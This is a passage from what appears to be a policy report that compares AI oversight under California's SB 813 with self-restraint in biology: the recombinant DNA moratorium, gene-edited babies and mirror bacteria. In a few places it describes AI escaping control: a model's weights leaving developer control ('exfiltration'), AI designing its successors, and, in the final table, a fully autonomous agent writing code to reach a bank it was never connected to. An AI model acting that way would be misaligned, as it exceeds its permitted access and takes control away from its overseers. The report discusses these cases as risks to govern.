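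Rif Saurous of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told a California Senate hearing in October that auditors were "under soft pressure" to stay on good terms with the companies. As a more direct remedy, the governor's panel suggested that state officials consider choosing the auditor for each evaluation. That would end shopping around for auditors, but developers could no longer leave a biased one. Supporters of d/acc might prefer some leniency from auditors to that risk.

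### Standards for agents

None of the rules so far sets how much an AI system may do by itself. Such a limit could come from technical standards bodies. The agency must consult these bodies where appropriate and should follow their work where practicable. The main one is a joint committee of the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC). It has published more than 20 AI standards, according to the Business Software Alliance.

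Some AI standards deal with autonomy. ISO/IEC 22989, a 2022 terminology standard, grades systems on a scale from no automation to full autonomy. ISO/IEC TS 8200, a 2024 technical specification, describes how to design automated systems so that a person can observe and take control of them. In February 2026 the Center for AI Standards and Innovation began an initiative to make AI agents secure and interoperable. This work is useful to companies that want to build better agents, but a developer could follow all of it and still sell an office agent that pays every invoice by itself, as long as a person could step in.

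SB 813 dealt less with AI autonomy as it developed. In the 2025 text, a certifier's plan had to explain how it would deal with "artificial intelligence model autonomy and exfiltration". Exfiltration usually means a model or its weights getting out of the developer's control. The act uses the word "autonomy" only once, in its definition of AI as a system that "varies in its level of autonomy". An invoice reader and an office agent are both AI under that definition, and an audit of either would examine the controls the company needs to comply with state law. McNerney had announced a separate bill on human oversight of AI in 2025, SB 833, but it covered only critical infrastructure, such as power or water supplies.

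The act leaves room for an autonomy standard. An IVO applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods, so one could propose Feng and colleagues' autonomy certificate. The working groups could also identify a standard that calls for a person's approval before an agent makes a payment. After a fraud, a lawyer could then cite the missing approval as evidence of carelessness. But engineers from competing AI companies will sit in those groups, and many of their employers sell agents. These engineers have no obvious reason to recommend a standard that would make their employers look careless.

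The governor's panel came closer to a limit on autonomy. It wants the state to be able to cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its successor without human input, and to require developers to disclose how much computing power they use to automate their own research. The cap would keep people in charge of one especially dangerous activity. The state could also enforce it against developers, and nobody proposes leaving it to voluntary standards.

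As it stands, SB 813 is more likely to help agents than tools. Bogen thinks audits could settle some of the worries that make companies hesitate to use AI, and companies have more to worry about with an agent than with an invoice reader. Suppose the furniture maker can buy an unaudited invoice reader for $50 a month or an audited office agent for $90. The audit might show that the agent's developer keeps good records, tests its safeguards and fixes the faults it finds. That could reasonably persuade the owner to let the agent pay the suppliers.

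## Recombinant DNA: a moratorium that scientists imposed on themselves

SB 813 relies on outside auditors to judge whether a company is careful. In 1974, a group of American biologists instead asked everyone in their field, themselves included, to postpone some experiments because nobody knew whether they were safe. No law required the pause, and nobody had fallen ill. The experiments put recombinant DNA, or spliced genetic material, into living cells that would copy it. Most of the work resumed within a year under safety conditions, which the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the US government's main funder of medical research, turned into detailed rules in 1976.

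### The letter of July 1974

In 1971 Janet Mertz, a graduate student in Paul Berg's laboratory at Stanford, told a summer course that she planned to put genes from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in small laboratory animals, into the bacterium *E. coli*. Robert Pollack, who taught the course, was alarmed because *E. coli* lives in the human gut, so an escaped strain might spread cancer genes. *Asilomar, Gene Cloning's Origins, and Its Commercial Fate* (Yi, 2025) describes how Mertz gave up the experiment, partly because she already had doubts about genetic engineering. Berg also held off because he couldn't be sure his staff would be safe.

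Other laboratories kept going. By the summer of 1973 Stanley Cohen at Stanford and Herbert Boyer at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) had made *E. coli* resistant to an antibiotic by inserting an engineered plasmid, a small ring of DNA that bacteria copy. Scientists at a conference that summer voted to ask the National Academy of Sciences to study the hazards, and the Academy turned to Berg.

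Berg's committee published its answer, the letter *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, in *Science* on 26 July 1974. In it, Berg, Baltimore and colleagues (1974) asked scientists throughout the world to defer two types of experiment.

- Type 1 would give bacteria resistance to antibiotics, or the ability to make toxins, that their strains didn't already have.
- Type 2 would join DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to plasmids or other DNA that copies itself.

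For a third kind of experiment, joining animal DNA to bacterial DNA, they asked colleagues only to weigh the work carefully, so much gene splicing could continue. They also asked NIH to set up an advisory committee and called for an international meeting early in 1975. They admitted that their concern rested on "judgments of potential rather than demonstrated risk".

The eleven signatories, who promised not to do the experiments, included Cohen and Boyer, the people best able to do them. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* calls this the first voluntary moratorium in the history of science and claims that everyone observed it. But nobody was inspecting laboratories, so a breach could have gone unnoticed.

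The pause did not cover commercial activity, and in November 1974 Stanford applied for a patent on Cohen and Boyer's methods. Yi reports that university officials worried about seeking a patent while telling other scientists to go slowly, but went ahead.

### What Asilomar decided

In February 1975, 150 people met at the Asilomar conference centre in California to decide whether to end the pause. According to NIH's *Recombinant DNA Research Guidelines* (1976), they included 52 scientists from 15 other countries, 16 journalists and four lawyers. A majority agreed that most of the work should resume, with safeguards.

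*Summary Statement of the Asilomar Conference on Recombinant DNA Molecules* (Berg, Baltimore and colleagues, 1975) set out the principles that scientists should build containment into the design of each experiment and match its strength to the estimated risk as closely as possible. It described four levels of precaution, from minimal, which meant little more than laboratory coats and no eating at the bench, to high, which required airlocks and showers on the way out.

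The more original idea was biological containment. Researchers would use bacteria and plasmids so weakened that they could hardly survive outside a laboratory. The participants expected this to make experiments safer "by many orders of magnitude".

They still wanted to defer experiments with DNA from highly dangerous germs, with genes for toxins, and with batches of more than ten litres of organisms that could make harmful products. Everything else was advice for individual scientists to use "as a guide" until national authorities wrote their own codes.

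### How the NIH guidelines worked

NIH's new advisory committee met immediately after Asilomar and had the conference's recommendations adopted as interim rules. NIH's own guidelines took another 16 months. Most of those who wrote to criticise a draft in 1975 thought it too lax. The final version, released on 23 June 1976, was stricter than the Asilomar recommendations.

Maxine Singer, a biochemist who had helped to organise Asilomar, explains the system in *A Summary of the National Institutes of Health (USA) Guidelines* (1977). Each experiment needed a level of physical containment, from P1 (ordinary good practice) to P4 (an isolated laboratory like those used for the deadliest germs), and a level of biological containment, from EK1 to EK3. EK1 was the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*, which rarely settles in the human bowel. In an EK2 system, no more than about one bacterium in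 100 million could be expected to survive outside the laboratory. EK3 was an EK2 system that had also passed tests in animals or people.

The requirements depended mostly on where the DNA came from.

| DNA put into *E. coli* | Required containment |
|---|---|
| Fragments from a harmless bacterium that already exchanges genes with *E. coli* | P1 and EK1 |
| Fragments from a harmless plant | P2 and EK1 |
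| Random fragments from a bird | P3 and EK2 |
| One purified, harmless fragment from a bird | P2 and EK2, or P3 and EK1 |
| Random fragments from a monkey or human | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |
| DNA from an animal virus | P4 and EK2, or P3 and EK3 |

Primate DNA required the most care because it was the most likely to contain genes that would work in people, or hidden viruses that could infect them. Random fragments were riskier than a purified one because nobody knew which genes they carried.

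The table also shows that the moratorium, which formally ended after seven months, lasted longer in practice. A scientist who wanted to do a Type 2 experiment in 1976 needed P4 or EK3, but few places had a P4 laboratory and no EK3 system existed in January 1977. Some Type 1 experiments also remained forbidden. The guidelines banned adding genes for highly potent toxins, and giving microbes a drug resistance that they don't naturally acquire if this could undermine treatment. Other bans covered dangerous germs, making plant diseases worse, large batches and any deliberate release of an engineered organism.

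### What made scientists comply

At first the field was small enough for personal pressure to work. The 1974 letter mentions only "several groups" planning such experiments, and Pollack could stop one of them by contacting Berg. The guidelines replaced personal pressure with a series of checks. NIH grant applicants had to estimate the hazard of their work and state how they would contain it. A biohazard committee at each institution certified that its laboratories met the requirements, and the experts who reviewed the grant also reviewed these precautions.

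The guidelines were not law, but an agency could act against anyone it funded who broke them. NIH paid for the vast majority of recombinant DNA projects, and the Congressional Research Service (1982) notes that other federal agencies agreed to require compliance from the researchers they funded.

NIH did use this power. In December 1977, because Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School had no signed agreement on file, it barred him from spending a grant on recombinant DNA, though he could still use it for other research. The Harvard Crimson (1977) reported that NIH discovered the agreement was missing only after the Environmental Defense Fund, a campaign group, asked it to investigate. A more serious breach came in 1980, when Martin Cline of the University of California, Los Angeles, used recombinant genes in experiments on patients in Israel and Italy without permission from NIH or his university.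 The threat of losing funding didn't prevent the experiments, for which the government later withheld $162,283 (Departmental Appeals Board, *UCLA School of Medicine, DAB No. 340*, 1982).

Competition also weakened compliance. In early 1977 Axel Ullrich, a researcher at UCSF, copied rat insulin genes using a plasmid that NIH had not yet certified. Yi reports that Ullrich mistakenly believed the plasmid was cleared, but that the team continued for weeks after learning of the breach before destroying the material. An observer in Boyer's laboratory at the time wrote that among the young scientists "it seemed almost chic not to know the NIH rules".

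Journals played a smaller part. The guidelines recommended that published papers describe the containment used. This let readers spot a breach, but only if the reporting was honest. Some people later doubted that the UCSF team had done its insulin experiment as published, because the team finished only three weeks after NIH certified the plasmid named in the paper.

### Companies and Congress

The guidelines did not bind companies that took no federal money. NIH expected many to comply anyway, and a number submitted their plans for approval. Cohen also defended Stanford's patent by saying that the university would require licensees to follow the guidelines. Yi finds little evidence that this controlled the race to make insulin.

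The rules still affected what companies did. Copying the human insulin gene required a P4 laboratory. Boyer, who co-founded Genentech in 1976, didn't want to work in one, so he had the gene made artificially. His rival Walter Gilbert, a Harvard chemist and co-founder of Biogen, took key experiments to Porton Down, the British biological warfare laboratory.

Several members of Congress wanted to extend the guidelines to industry. The National Library of Medicine's *The Controversy over the Regulation of Recombinant DNA Research, 1975-1981* attributes their failure to a three-way split between members who wanted a strong law, members who trusted scientists to regulate themselves, and members who wanted to leave room for local rules. NIH's director, Donald Fredrickson, feared that cities and states would impose conflicting requirements. Scientists lobbied against legislation, and Cohen was among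 its most active opponents.

### Cambridge makes its own rules

Fredrickson's fear came true in Cambridge, Massachusetts, the home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT). *Asilomar Goes Underground* (Scheffler, 2025) describes how the city's mayor, Alfred Vellucci, learned of Harvard's plan for a P3 laboratory from a newspaper story in June 1976. Vellucci, who had long fought the universities over parking and building, asked why anyone would do such work in one of the most densely populated cities in the country.

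That summer the city council imposed a three-month moratorium on all recombinant DNA work and appointed a review board of residents, including clerical workers, doctors and a former mayor. In January 1977 the board accepted the NIH guidelines and added to them, although it could have recommended a ban. The city then passed an ordinance that banned P4 work, made the guidelines compulsory and set up a committee to oversee the universities' own biohazard committees. The ordinance was a law, although the National Library of Medicine's first history states that no proposed local controls became law. David Baltimore, the MIT virologist who had signed Berg's letter, complained to his university that the city forbade research that NIH allowed.

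When companies arrived, they liked the ordinance more than the scientists had. Biogen was free to go elsewhere, but it wanted to be near MIT and Harvard, and nearby towns had no settled rules. In 1981 Biogen accepted inspections, health monitoring and a separate approval process for large-scale production. It objected mainly to renewing its permit every year, because the city could then shut down an expensive plant at any time, and the council settled for an annual inspection. Another company, the Genetics Institute, gave up a site in neighbouring Somerville after residents objected and the city considered a ban, and eventually moved to Cambridge. By 2024 about 90 communities in the Boston area had their own rules.

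Cambridge's approval was in effect a licence, but no single city controlled the industry, so a supporter of d/acc might accept local rules like this more easily than a national agency.

### Why the rules became looser

Berg and Singer wanted strict precautions at the start, to be revised as evidence came in, and they had expected the rules to loosen. NIH made a major revision in December 1978 and further changes every few months after that. It also paid for experiments to measure the risks.

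Most of the evidence suggested that the risk was low. Even in 1976, NIH thought that foreign genes would usually be a burden to a microbe. It estimated that an engineered strain growing 10% more slowly than its natural rivals would shrink from 90% of a population to one in a million in little more than a week. A gene for drug resistance was an exception, since it could help the microbe survive. Within a few years, most scientists had concluded that the dangers were minimal.

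An accident-free record under strict rules can't show by itself whether the danger was small or the precautions worked. The record after the rules were loosened is better evidence that the danger was small. But politics and money also favoured loosening them. Scheffler links the federal changes to the Reagan administration's general dislike of regulation, and Cambridge's councillors came to see biotechnology as a source of jobs and taxes. In June 1982, while Biogen was seeking permission to expand, one of its technicians mistakenly poured five gallons of engineered *E. coli* down a sink. The city questioned the company closely, but the expansion went ahead. Vellucci, once the loudest critic, told the head of the Genetics Institute before a public hearing that he was going to "roast" him.

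### What the critics say

Science for the People, a left-wing group of scientists, wrote to the participants before Asilomar that the public had to share in the decision. The organisers considered inviting one of its allies, the MIT biologist Ethan Signer, but dropped the idea after he proposed discussing eugenics and who would control the research. At the opening session Baltimore ruled out discussion of the genetic engineering of people and military uses. The historian Charles Weiner, quoted by the campaign site GMWatch (2025), wrote that the meeting dealt with "the means, not the ends".

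Limiting the discussion to laboratory safety helped 150 people reach agreement in less than four days, but it also changed what everybody else argued about. *Shifting Values and Shifting Risks* (2025), a history of the debate in Germany and the United States, finds that concern moved from the ethics of altering human beings to the danger of escaped microbes. Signer had asked who would decide how gene manipulation was used, and on whom. Even P4 containment, the strictest level, could not settle that question, and scientists faced it again once they could edit the genes of embryos.

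The critics also have a good case about the public. The Cambridge board spent months on a technical subject and reached a moderate conclusion, which suggests that scientists had less to fear from ordinary people than they thought. But public involvement went less smoothly for the Genetics Institute in Somerville.

Scholars returned to these arguments for the fiftieth anniversary in 2025. In *Taking responsibility*, Hurlbut (2025) considers the model of scientists governing themselves more important than any particular rule. Scheffler puts more weight on the local regulations, which he thinks helped the industry grow by giving investors some certainty. In *Asilomar Across the Atlantic*, Cassata and de Chadarevian (2025) add that a European scientific body helped shape guidelines on both continents. According to the Science History Institute's *2025 Gordon Cain Conference*, an anniversary meeting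 brought in a broader group of people than the original and covered subjects the original had avoided, including biological weapons.

### A pause that became a set of conditions

Berg's committee asked for a moratorium on gene splicing experiments only until scientists had assessed the hazards or found ways to contain them, so everyone knew in advance how the pause would end. The Biological Weapons Convention, which took effect a month after Asilomar, was a lasting renunciation made by treaty between states, as Imperiale and Casadevall (2025) point out in *Two golden anniversaries in the biological sciences*.

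Even the outright bans of 1976 proved temporary. NIH forbade anyone it funded to release engineered organisms on purpose, but Greenfieldboyce (2025), reporting on the anniversary, describes researchers planning microbes that would live outdoors, for example in concrete, where they would find and repair cracks.

The same approach to AI would probably produce contained agents rather than tools. Developers would pause work on some kinds of agent, agree on safeguards, and then build those agents. The weakened bacteria of EK2 are the closest parallel to a tool, because scientists limited what the organism could do by itself to make the research acceptable. They accepted weaker limits once the danger seemed smaller.

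NIH was also a gatekeeper. It decided which plasmids and bacteria counted as safe, and a university scientist it refused had few other sources of funding. Companies could ignore a refusal, so NIH's power was less like a licensing agency's, but this left commercial work uncovered as the industry grew. Scheffler estimates that such work soon made up 95% or more of all use of recombinant DNA. Because the norm depended on one public funder, within about a decade it no longer covered most of the work, except where a city such as Cambridge had written it into law.

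## Heritable genome editing and mirror bacteria: norms under pressure

The biologists of 1974 expected to resume their experiments once they knew how to do them safely. Biologists have since tried to abstain from two kinds of work indefinitely. They agreed not to make gene-edited babies, but a Chinese researcher made some within three years. They also gave up the aim of building mirror bacteria, organisms made of mirror-image molecules, before anyone could build one.

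### The agreement of 2015

Genome editing changes a cell's DNA at a chosen place. The best-known tool, CRISPR, uses a strand of RNA to guide a DNA-cutting protein to the right spot. It has made editing quick and cheap since about 2012. A change to a patient's blood cells dies with the patient, but a change to an embryo can reach every cell of the future child, including the eggs or sperm, and so pass to later generations. Scientists call this heritable or germline editing.

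Opposition to heritable genome editing is older than CRISPR. Cook-Deegan, in *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a history written for the US bioethics commission in 1997, found that every country that had addressed the practice had restricted it. Germany and Denmark made it a crime, while NIH's review committee announced only that it would not "at present" consider proposals. Researchers gave up little under these restrictions, because nobody could yet edit an embryo reliably.

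In December 2015, with CRISPR in wide use, the American and Chinese academies and Britain's Royal Society held a summit in Washington. The organising committee included Paul Berg and David Baltimore, who had both signed the 1974 letter. Issues in Science and Technology's *On Human Gene Editing* reprints its conclusions. The committee wanted basic research to continue, even on human embryos, but said nobody should use an edited embryo to start a pregnancy. As LaBarbera summarises, it considered any clinical use irresponsible until scientists had resolved questions of safety and effectiveness and society broadly agreed that the proposed use was appropriate. No proposal met these criteria in 2015, and the committee wanted the question "revisited on a regular basis", according to the extract in *Human germline gene editing holds great promise, dire possibilities*.

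Experiments can settle whether editing is safe, as they largely did for gene splicing, but not whether society agrees. The committee named nobody to decide when society had agreed.

### He Jiankui's experiment

In November 2018, just before a second summit opened in Hong Kong, news broke that He Jiankui, a biophysicist in Shenzhen, had edited embryos that became twin girls. He had tried to disable the gene for a protein that most strains of HIV use to enter cells. The girls' father had HIV, but clinics could already keep a father from passing on the virus by washing his sperm, so the girls gained little from an untested procedure. A third child with edited genes was born in 2019.

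More than 100 Chinese scientists signed a letter condemning the experiment, and He Jiankui's university dismissed him. The National Academies' *Statement by the Organizing Committee of the Second International Summit* (2018) also condemned it and noted that the first summit's organisers had already called clinical use irresponsible, but said it was time to map out a responsible path towards clinical trials. In December 2019, a Shenzhen court found that He's team had forged ethics documents and sentenced him to three years in prison and a fine of 3 million yuan, then about $430,000, for practising medicine illegally.

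The norm didn't prevent the births. Several American scientists had heard about the plan, and some had advised against it, but none spoke out publicly. In 1971 Robert Pollack had stopped a worrying experiment just by raising his concerns with Berg. But Berg's laboratory had doubts of its own, whereas He Jiankui seems to have expected acclaim.

Colleagues' disapproval still had some effect. He Jiankui worked in secret, presumably because an honest application would have failed, and he lost his standing before any court had heard the case. Cook-Deegan describes a similar penalty for Martin Cline, who broke the NIH guidelines in 1980. Cline remained a scientist but lost his department chairmanship and several grants, and most molecular biologists still associated his name with the violation more than 15 years later. Such a penalty deters people who want a scientific career, but it matters less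 to anyone who already works outside universities.

### What the law adds

Many countries prohibit heritable genome editing. The bioethicist Françoise Baylis and three colleagues surveyed 106 countries in 2020 and found relevant policies in 96. Of those, 75 prohibited the use of edited embryos to start a pregnancy, though five of the 75 allowed exceptions, and no country expressly permitted it. Not all of these prohibitions have the force of law, because the survey counted guidelines and ethical codes along with statutes. China was one of the 75, but when He Jiankui began his work its prohibition was a ministry guideline with no criminal penalty, so prosecutors charged him with practising medicine illegally. China made implanting edited embryos a specific crime in March 2021, punishable by up to seven years in prison.

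The United States relies on a budget rule to block clinical trials of heritable genome editing. A company that wants to test a new treatment on people must apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), and may start 30 days after the FDA receives the application unless the agency objects. Since December 2015, Congress has included a clause in its annual spending laws that forbids the FDA to spend money on acknowledging any application that involves an embryo with a heritable modification. The law treats such an application as not received, so the 30 days never begin and no trial can lawfully start. The clause doesn't prohibit editing embryos in a laboratory, and it lapses unless Congress renews it each year. In 2019 a House subcommittee left it out, and the full committee restored it.

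A licensing agency that refuses an applicant can say what evidence it would need to approve the application. The FDA can't do that for embryo editing because it isn't allowed to consider applications. A supporter of d/acc might find a rule that applies equally to everyone less objectionable than an agency that picks winners, but the rule leaves officials knowing little about the work. Cook-Deegan saw this happen after the government stopped funding research on in vitro fertilisation (IVF). Private clinics carried on, and the government lost its most direct means of influencing them.

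Cook-Deegan also warned that lawmakers would ban more than they intended. His example was mitochondrial replacement, which lets a woman avoid passing on a disease carried in her mitochondria, cell structures with a few dozen genes of their own. The procedure gives the child healthy mitochondria from another woman's egg without editing any genes. Britain now permits it, while the American budget rule has blocked it along with embryo editing.

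### Calls for a moratorium

In March 2019, Berg, Baylis, the CRISPR pioneer Emmanuelle Charpentier and 15 others called in *Nature* for a moratorium on heritable genome editing. Each country would pledge not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years, and could then permit a particular use after public consultation. A commentary from the University of Nottingham called it puzzling that the pledge would be voluntary, since countries can and do write moratoria into law.

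Even the word "moratorium" has been disputed. When reporters asked about the proposal, an adviser to the World Health Organization (WHO) said that a "vague moratorium" would not help. The Hastings Center's *Moratorium on Human Genome Editing* replies that the proposal was quite specific, and that even people who dislike the word would admit that scientists had already imposed an "effective moratorium" on themselves. In May 2025 three professional and industry bodies for cell and gene therapy asked for a ten-year pause. Governments have not agreed to a worldwide pause.

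### The start-ups

Since 2025 several American companies have said they want to make heritable editing possible. Undark's *The Push for Artificial Inheritance* describes a meeting of about 100 people in Berkeley in June 2025, where the organisers wanted to introduce investors to companies and scientists to entrepreneurs. Some participants hoped to prevent disease, while others were interested in making children smarter and stronger, which would be a much larger market.

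| Company | What it has said | Where it stands |
|---|---|---|
| Bootstrap Bio | Interested in developing embryo editing, possibly for use in pregnancies | No public report of an edited pregnancy |
| Manhattan Genomics | The same | Closed in March 2026 after a dispute between its founders |
| Origin Genomics | Wants to correct severe inherited diseases | Tests its editors on cells in New York |
| Preventive | Wants to correct severe inherited diseases | Does preclinical research; has raised $30 million |

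Cathy Tie, a co-founder of Manhattan Genomics, started Origin Genomics after the closure. NPR's *This startup wants to prove gene-editing embryos is safe* (2026) describes a September visit to its laboratory. Scientists there were taking stem cells from embryos donated by couples with inherited diseases in their families, to see which editors could correct the mutations. Tie called one of the experiments "the very first step". Origin says it is "solely focused on research", and it plans to offer mitochondrial replacement only if American legislators authorise it.

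Preventive's backers include Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, and Brian Armstrong, the head of the cryptocurrency exchange Coinbase. Bibaleze's *Otroci po naročilu*, a Slovenian summary of press reports, says the company has considered working in the United Arab Emirates, one of the five countries in Baylis's survey with exceptions to their bans. Preventive's founder, Lucas Harrington, denies any current plan to implant embryos and promises to publish results, good or bad, before considering a trial.

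None of these companies has openly proposed to break the law. They promise research, ethics review and a focus on grave diseases, which suggests they still care how other scientists see them. But the 2015 norm no longer makes the goal itself disreputable enough to deter investors. For the American companies, the budget rule is now probably the bigger obstacle, and they could avoid it by moving abroad.

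Few couples would need embryo editing to avoid passing on a disease, because clinics can already test IVF embryos and implant a healthy one. Tie mentions Huntington's disease and cystic fibrosis, and says that hundreds of millions of people have inherited diseases. But if one parent carries a single copy of the Huntington's mutation, each embryo has a 50% chance of not inheriting it, so a couple with five embryos has a 97% chance of at least one without it. Editing would help mainly where testing can't, for example when both parents have cystic fibrosis and every embryo will inherit it. Because such couples are few, a company that needed many customers would have a reason to look beyond disease.

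### The danger of mirror bacteria

Many of life's molecules can exist in two forms that mirror each other like a pair of hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and its DNA from right-handed units. A mirror bacterium would reverse both. Evolution can't produce one, because every important molecule would have to flip at once. But chemists can already make some large mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA, and other researchers are learning to assemble ordinary cells from non-living parts. Someone who combined the two skills could build a mirror cell.

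In December 2024, 38 scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria in *Confronting risks of mirror life* (Adamala, Agashe and colleagues, 2024). They argue that the danger starts with the immune system, which recognises invaders largely by the shape of their molecules. In experiments, mirror proteins resisted being cut into the fragments that immune cells use to identify an intruder, and didn't reliably trigger antibodies. The body normally clears bacteria that enter through small breaks in the skin or gut, but mirror bacteria might go on multiplying. They wouldn't need to adapt to a particular host, so they could infect people, animals and plants.

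Outside the body, the viruses that kill ordinary bacteria couldn't infect mirror bacteria, and many predators and natural antibiotics might also fail against them. They would have trouble finding food, because most sugars in nature have the wrong handedness for them. But some nutrients have no handedness, and the common bacterium *E. coli* can grow on those alone. Adamala and colleagues can't rule out that mirror bacteria could become an invasive species that causes lethal infections in a large share of plant and animal species, including humans.

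Nobody has observed a mirror bacterium, so the case that one would be dangerous rests on a chain of inferences. British scientific advisers say reversed molecules might also make it harder for a bacterium to infect ordinary cells, according to KZ24 News' *Опасность зеркальной жизни*, a Russian-language news report. Adamala and colleagues call their analysis "necessarily uncertain", but they think the burden of proof lies with anyone who wants to build one.

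They also reject the solution that worked for gene splicing. Scientists could weaken a mirror bacterium, as they weakened *E. coli* in the 1970s, by making it depend on a nutrient found only in laboratories. But it might still escape through evolution or human error, and once one team had built a safe version, another could remove the safeguards fairly easily. Antibiotics and resistant crops could protect some people and fields, but nobody could spread them through whole ecosystems.

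The benefits of mirror bacteria look small by comparison. Mirror molecules make promising drugs because the body breaks them down slowly, but chemists can make them without mirror bacteria. Adamala and colleagues therefore want that chemistry to continue, but they want funders to refuse to support any attempt to create the bacteria. They would also stop anyone from making a full mirror genome or a full set of mirror proteins, and would consider monitoring who buys the ingredients. The distinction between mirror molecules and mirror bacteria resembles the one between a tool and an agent, since the molecules can't multiply or evolve by themselves.

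### Stopping before anyone could start

Some of the 38 had themselves hoped to build mirror bacteria, and most were sceptical of the danger until they studied it. Two of them wrote in 2025, in Think Global Health's *Mirror Life*, that to their knowledge all research with that goal had stopped. Nobody inspects laboratories to confirm this, but it is plausible because researchers gave up little by stopping. The bacteria were at least a decade away, no company was waiting to sell them, and an escape would have endangered the scientists along with everyone else.

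Nearly 100 researchers, funders and policymakers signed a similar statement after a meeting at Asilomar in February 2025, and conferences followed in Paris, Manchester and Singapore. In June 2026 Imperiale and Casadevall applied a test they had devised for dangerous experiments on viruses. They ask whether the work addresses a serious threat to humanity, whether suitable experts have weighed it, and whether its risks can be reduced. They concluded that making mirror organisms fails the test. The virologist Simon Wain-Hobson, a frequent critic of the pair, notes that they have strongly defended gain-of-function research on viruses, but he quotes their conclusion on mirror organisms with approval in *More tedium to call out* (2026). The norm against making mirror bacteria therefore probably doesn't depend on one side of the dispute over virus research.

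Governments have started to act as well. On 28 July 2026 the United States published a policy forbidding federal funding for dangerous gain-of-function research. A footnote extends the ban to creating mirror organisms (Wain-Hobson, *New USG policy for stopping dangerous GOF research*, 2026). Offenders can lose federal funding for up to five years (Mondaq, *New Federal Policy Prohibits Certain Gain-of-Function Research And Restricts Certain International Projects*, 2026). Universities must also monitor some research that the government doesn't fund. But a private laboratory with no federal money could ignore the policy, just as companies could ignore the NIH guidelines in 1976.

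The policy research organisation RAND wants the United States to go well beyond a funding rule and seek joint restraint with other scientific powers, especially China, according to Homeland Security News Wire's *A U.S. Strategy to Prevent the Creation of Mirror Life*. RAND's analysts expect few reliable warning signs, and think some scientists may go ahead because they doubt the danger or trust their own containment. A government might even believe it could control mirror bacteria as a weapon. The Straits Times' *Mirror life and why we should avoid creating it* calls for suppliers to screen orders of synthetic DNA and RNA. Suppliers that could refuse customers would control access, though only to a few unusual materials.

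### What makes restraint last

Some researchers have tried to study restraint systematically. The *Resisted Technological Temptations Project* by AI Impacts, a group that studies the future of AI, looked for cases in which someone could have gained a lot from a technology but held back out of concern for harm to others. By October 2023 the group had investigated three such cases, according to its *Incentivized technologies not pursued*.

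- Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, might be worth $1–10 trillion a year and cost a thousandth of that. Climate scientists and campaigners blocked even small experiments.
- Several countries banned nuclear power or regulated it so heavily that few companies built plants. American safety rules raised construction costs about tenfold.
- Deliberately infecting volunteers could have sped up Covid vaccines by a month or more. Ethics boards and medical custom stood in the way until other trials had already proved several vaccines.

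Rick Korzekwa found in AI Impacts' *What stops valuable technologies from being pursued?* that social norms could hold back very valuable technologies, especially when regulators enforced them. Prominent scientists had great influence early on and could also undo a norm. After the editor of a major climate journal broke the taboo on geoengineering, the number of papers on it grew more than 20-fold in two years. Accidents such as Fukushima gave opponents an argument that lasted for decades. Blocking the use of a technology also slowed its improvement, which kept it unattractive.

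This is thin evidence. The group found its cases by brainstorming, asking people and searching the literature, and it looked for examples of restraint. Without comparing them with equally tempting technologies that went ahead, it can't tell which features led to restraint. Two of the three cases depended on regulators or ethics boards, so they show little about norms without enforcement. Korzekwa's main doubt is how strong the temptation was. A faster vaccine would have saved many lives, but Pfizer might not have earned much more from it. AI Impacts lists the genetic engineering of humans as a plausible case but had not investigated it.

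Matthijs Maas has collected far more cases, about 160 by his own count, many of which still need proper analysis. In *Paths Untaken* (Verfassungsblog, 2022), he notes that states abandoned most of the 31–38 nuclear weapons programmes they started or considered. His cases suggest that restraint is easier when development takes a long time, the payoff is uncertain and nothing makes money along the way. It also helps if one institution controls the work or the public dislikes it. Maas thinks AI has fewer of these advantages. But motives are hard to establish. Maas attributes the decline of early electric cars to drivers who found petrol cars more masculine, while poor batteries are at least as good an explanation.

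None of this research proves which conditions matter most, but four of them help to explain why the two norms have fared so differently.

| Condition | Heritable editing | Mirror bacteria |
|---|---|---|
| Commercial reward | Small for rare diseases, perhaps large for enhancement | Small, since chemists can make the useful molecules anyway |
| Capable actors | Many; a small team with access to a fertility clinic | None yet; would need perhaps $500 million to $1 billion |
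| Visibility of a breach | Low; an edited baby looks like any other | Purchases might reveal an attempt, but only if someone checks |
| Agreement on the line | Broad for now, but not on when to lift it | Broad on the organism, unsettled on its components |

The cost estimate for mirror bacteria comes from James Smith, one of the 38, in an interview with 80,000 Hours. Commercial reward probably explains much of what has changed in embryo editing since 2018. A small team could already do it then, and a breach is no easier to spot now, but investors have become willing to pay for the research. Editing has also become more precise, which weakens the safety objection and would have encouraged some scientists even without investors.

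The number of capable actors matters most when a single breach is enough to do the harm. If each capable group has a 1% chance per year of breaking a norm, the chance that at least one breaks it within 30 years is about 45% with two groups and more than 99% with 20. A breach in embryo editing would be a serious wrong to one family and might lead to new laws, as He Jiankui's did in China, but the first breach with mirror bacteria could do irreversible harm.

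Mainstream scientists mostly left human cloning alone, but Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* recalls that two fertility doctors, Zavos and Antinori, and a company linked to the Raelians, a religious sect, tried it anyway. There is no good reason to believe that they succeeded. They failed because cloning was difficult, and technical difficulty currently protects against mirror bacteria too. The two scientists writing for Think Global Health expect that protection to weaken over the next 10 to 30 years, so they want governments to turn the norm into law before anyone can make the bacteria.

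## AI developers' own pauses and refusals

AI developers have had to decide whether to hold back with their products already on sale, whereas the biologists who gave up on mirror bacteria did so at least ten years before anyone could have made one. When Mitchell and colleagues argued in February 2025 that nobody should develop fully autonomous agents, companies had been marketing AI agents for only a few months. Since then several developers have paused or delayed something, mostly in the second half of 2026, but almost none has given up building agents.

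### The case against full autonomy

Applied to the furniture maker's invoices, Mitchell and colleagues' five grades of autonomy look like this.

| Level | What the model decides | With an invoice |
|---|---|---|
| Simple processor | Nothing about what the program does next | It summarises the invoice and the program displays the summary |
| Router | Which of several preset paths to follow | It sends the invoice to the "pay" or the "query" pile |
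| Tool call | Which function to run, and with what details | It picks the payment function and fills in the amount |
| Multi-step agent | What to do next and when to stop | It works through the mailbox until it has paid every supplier |
| Fully autonomous agent | What new code to write and run | It writes a program to reach a bank that its developer never connected |
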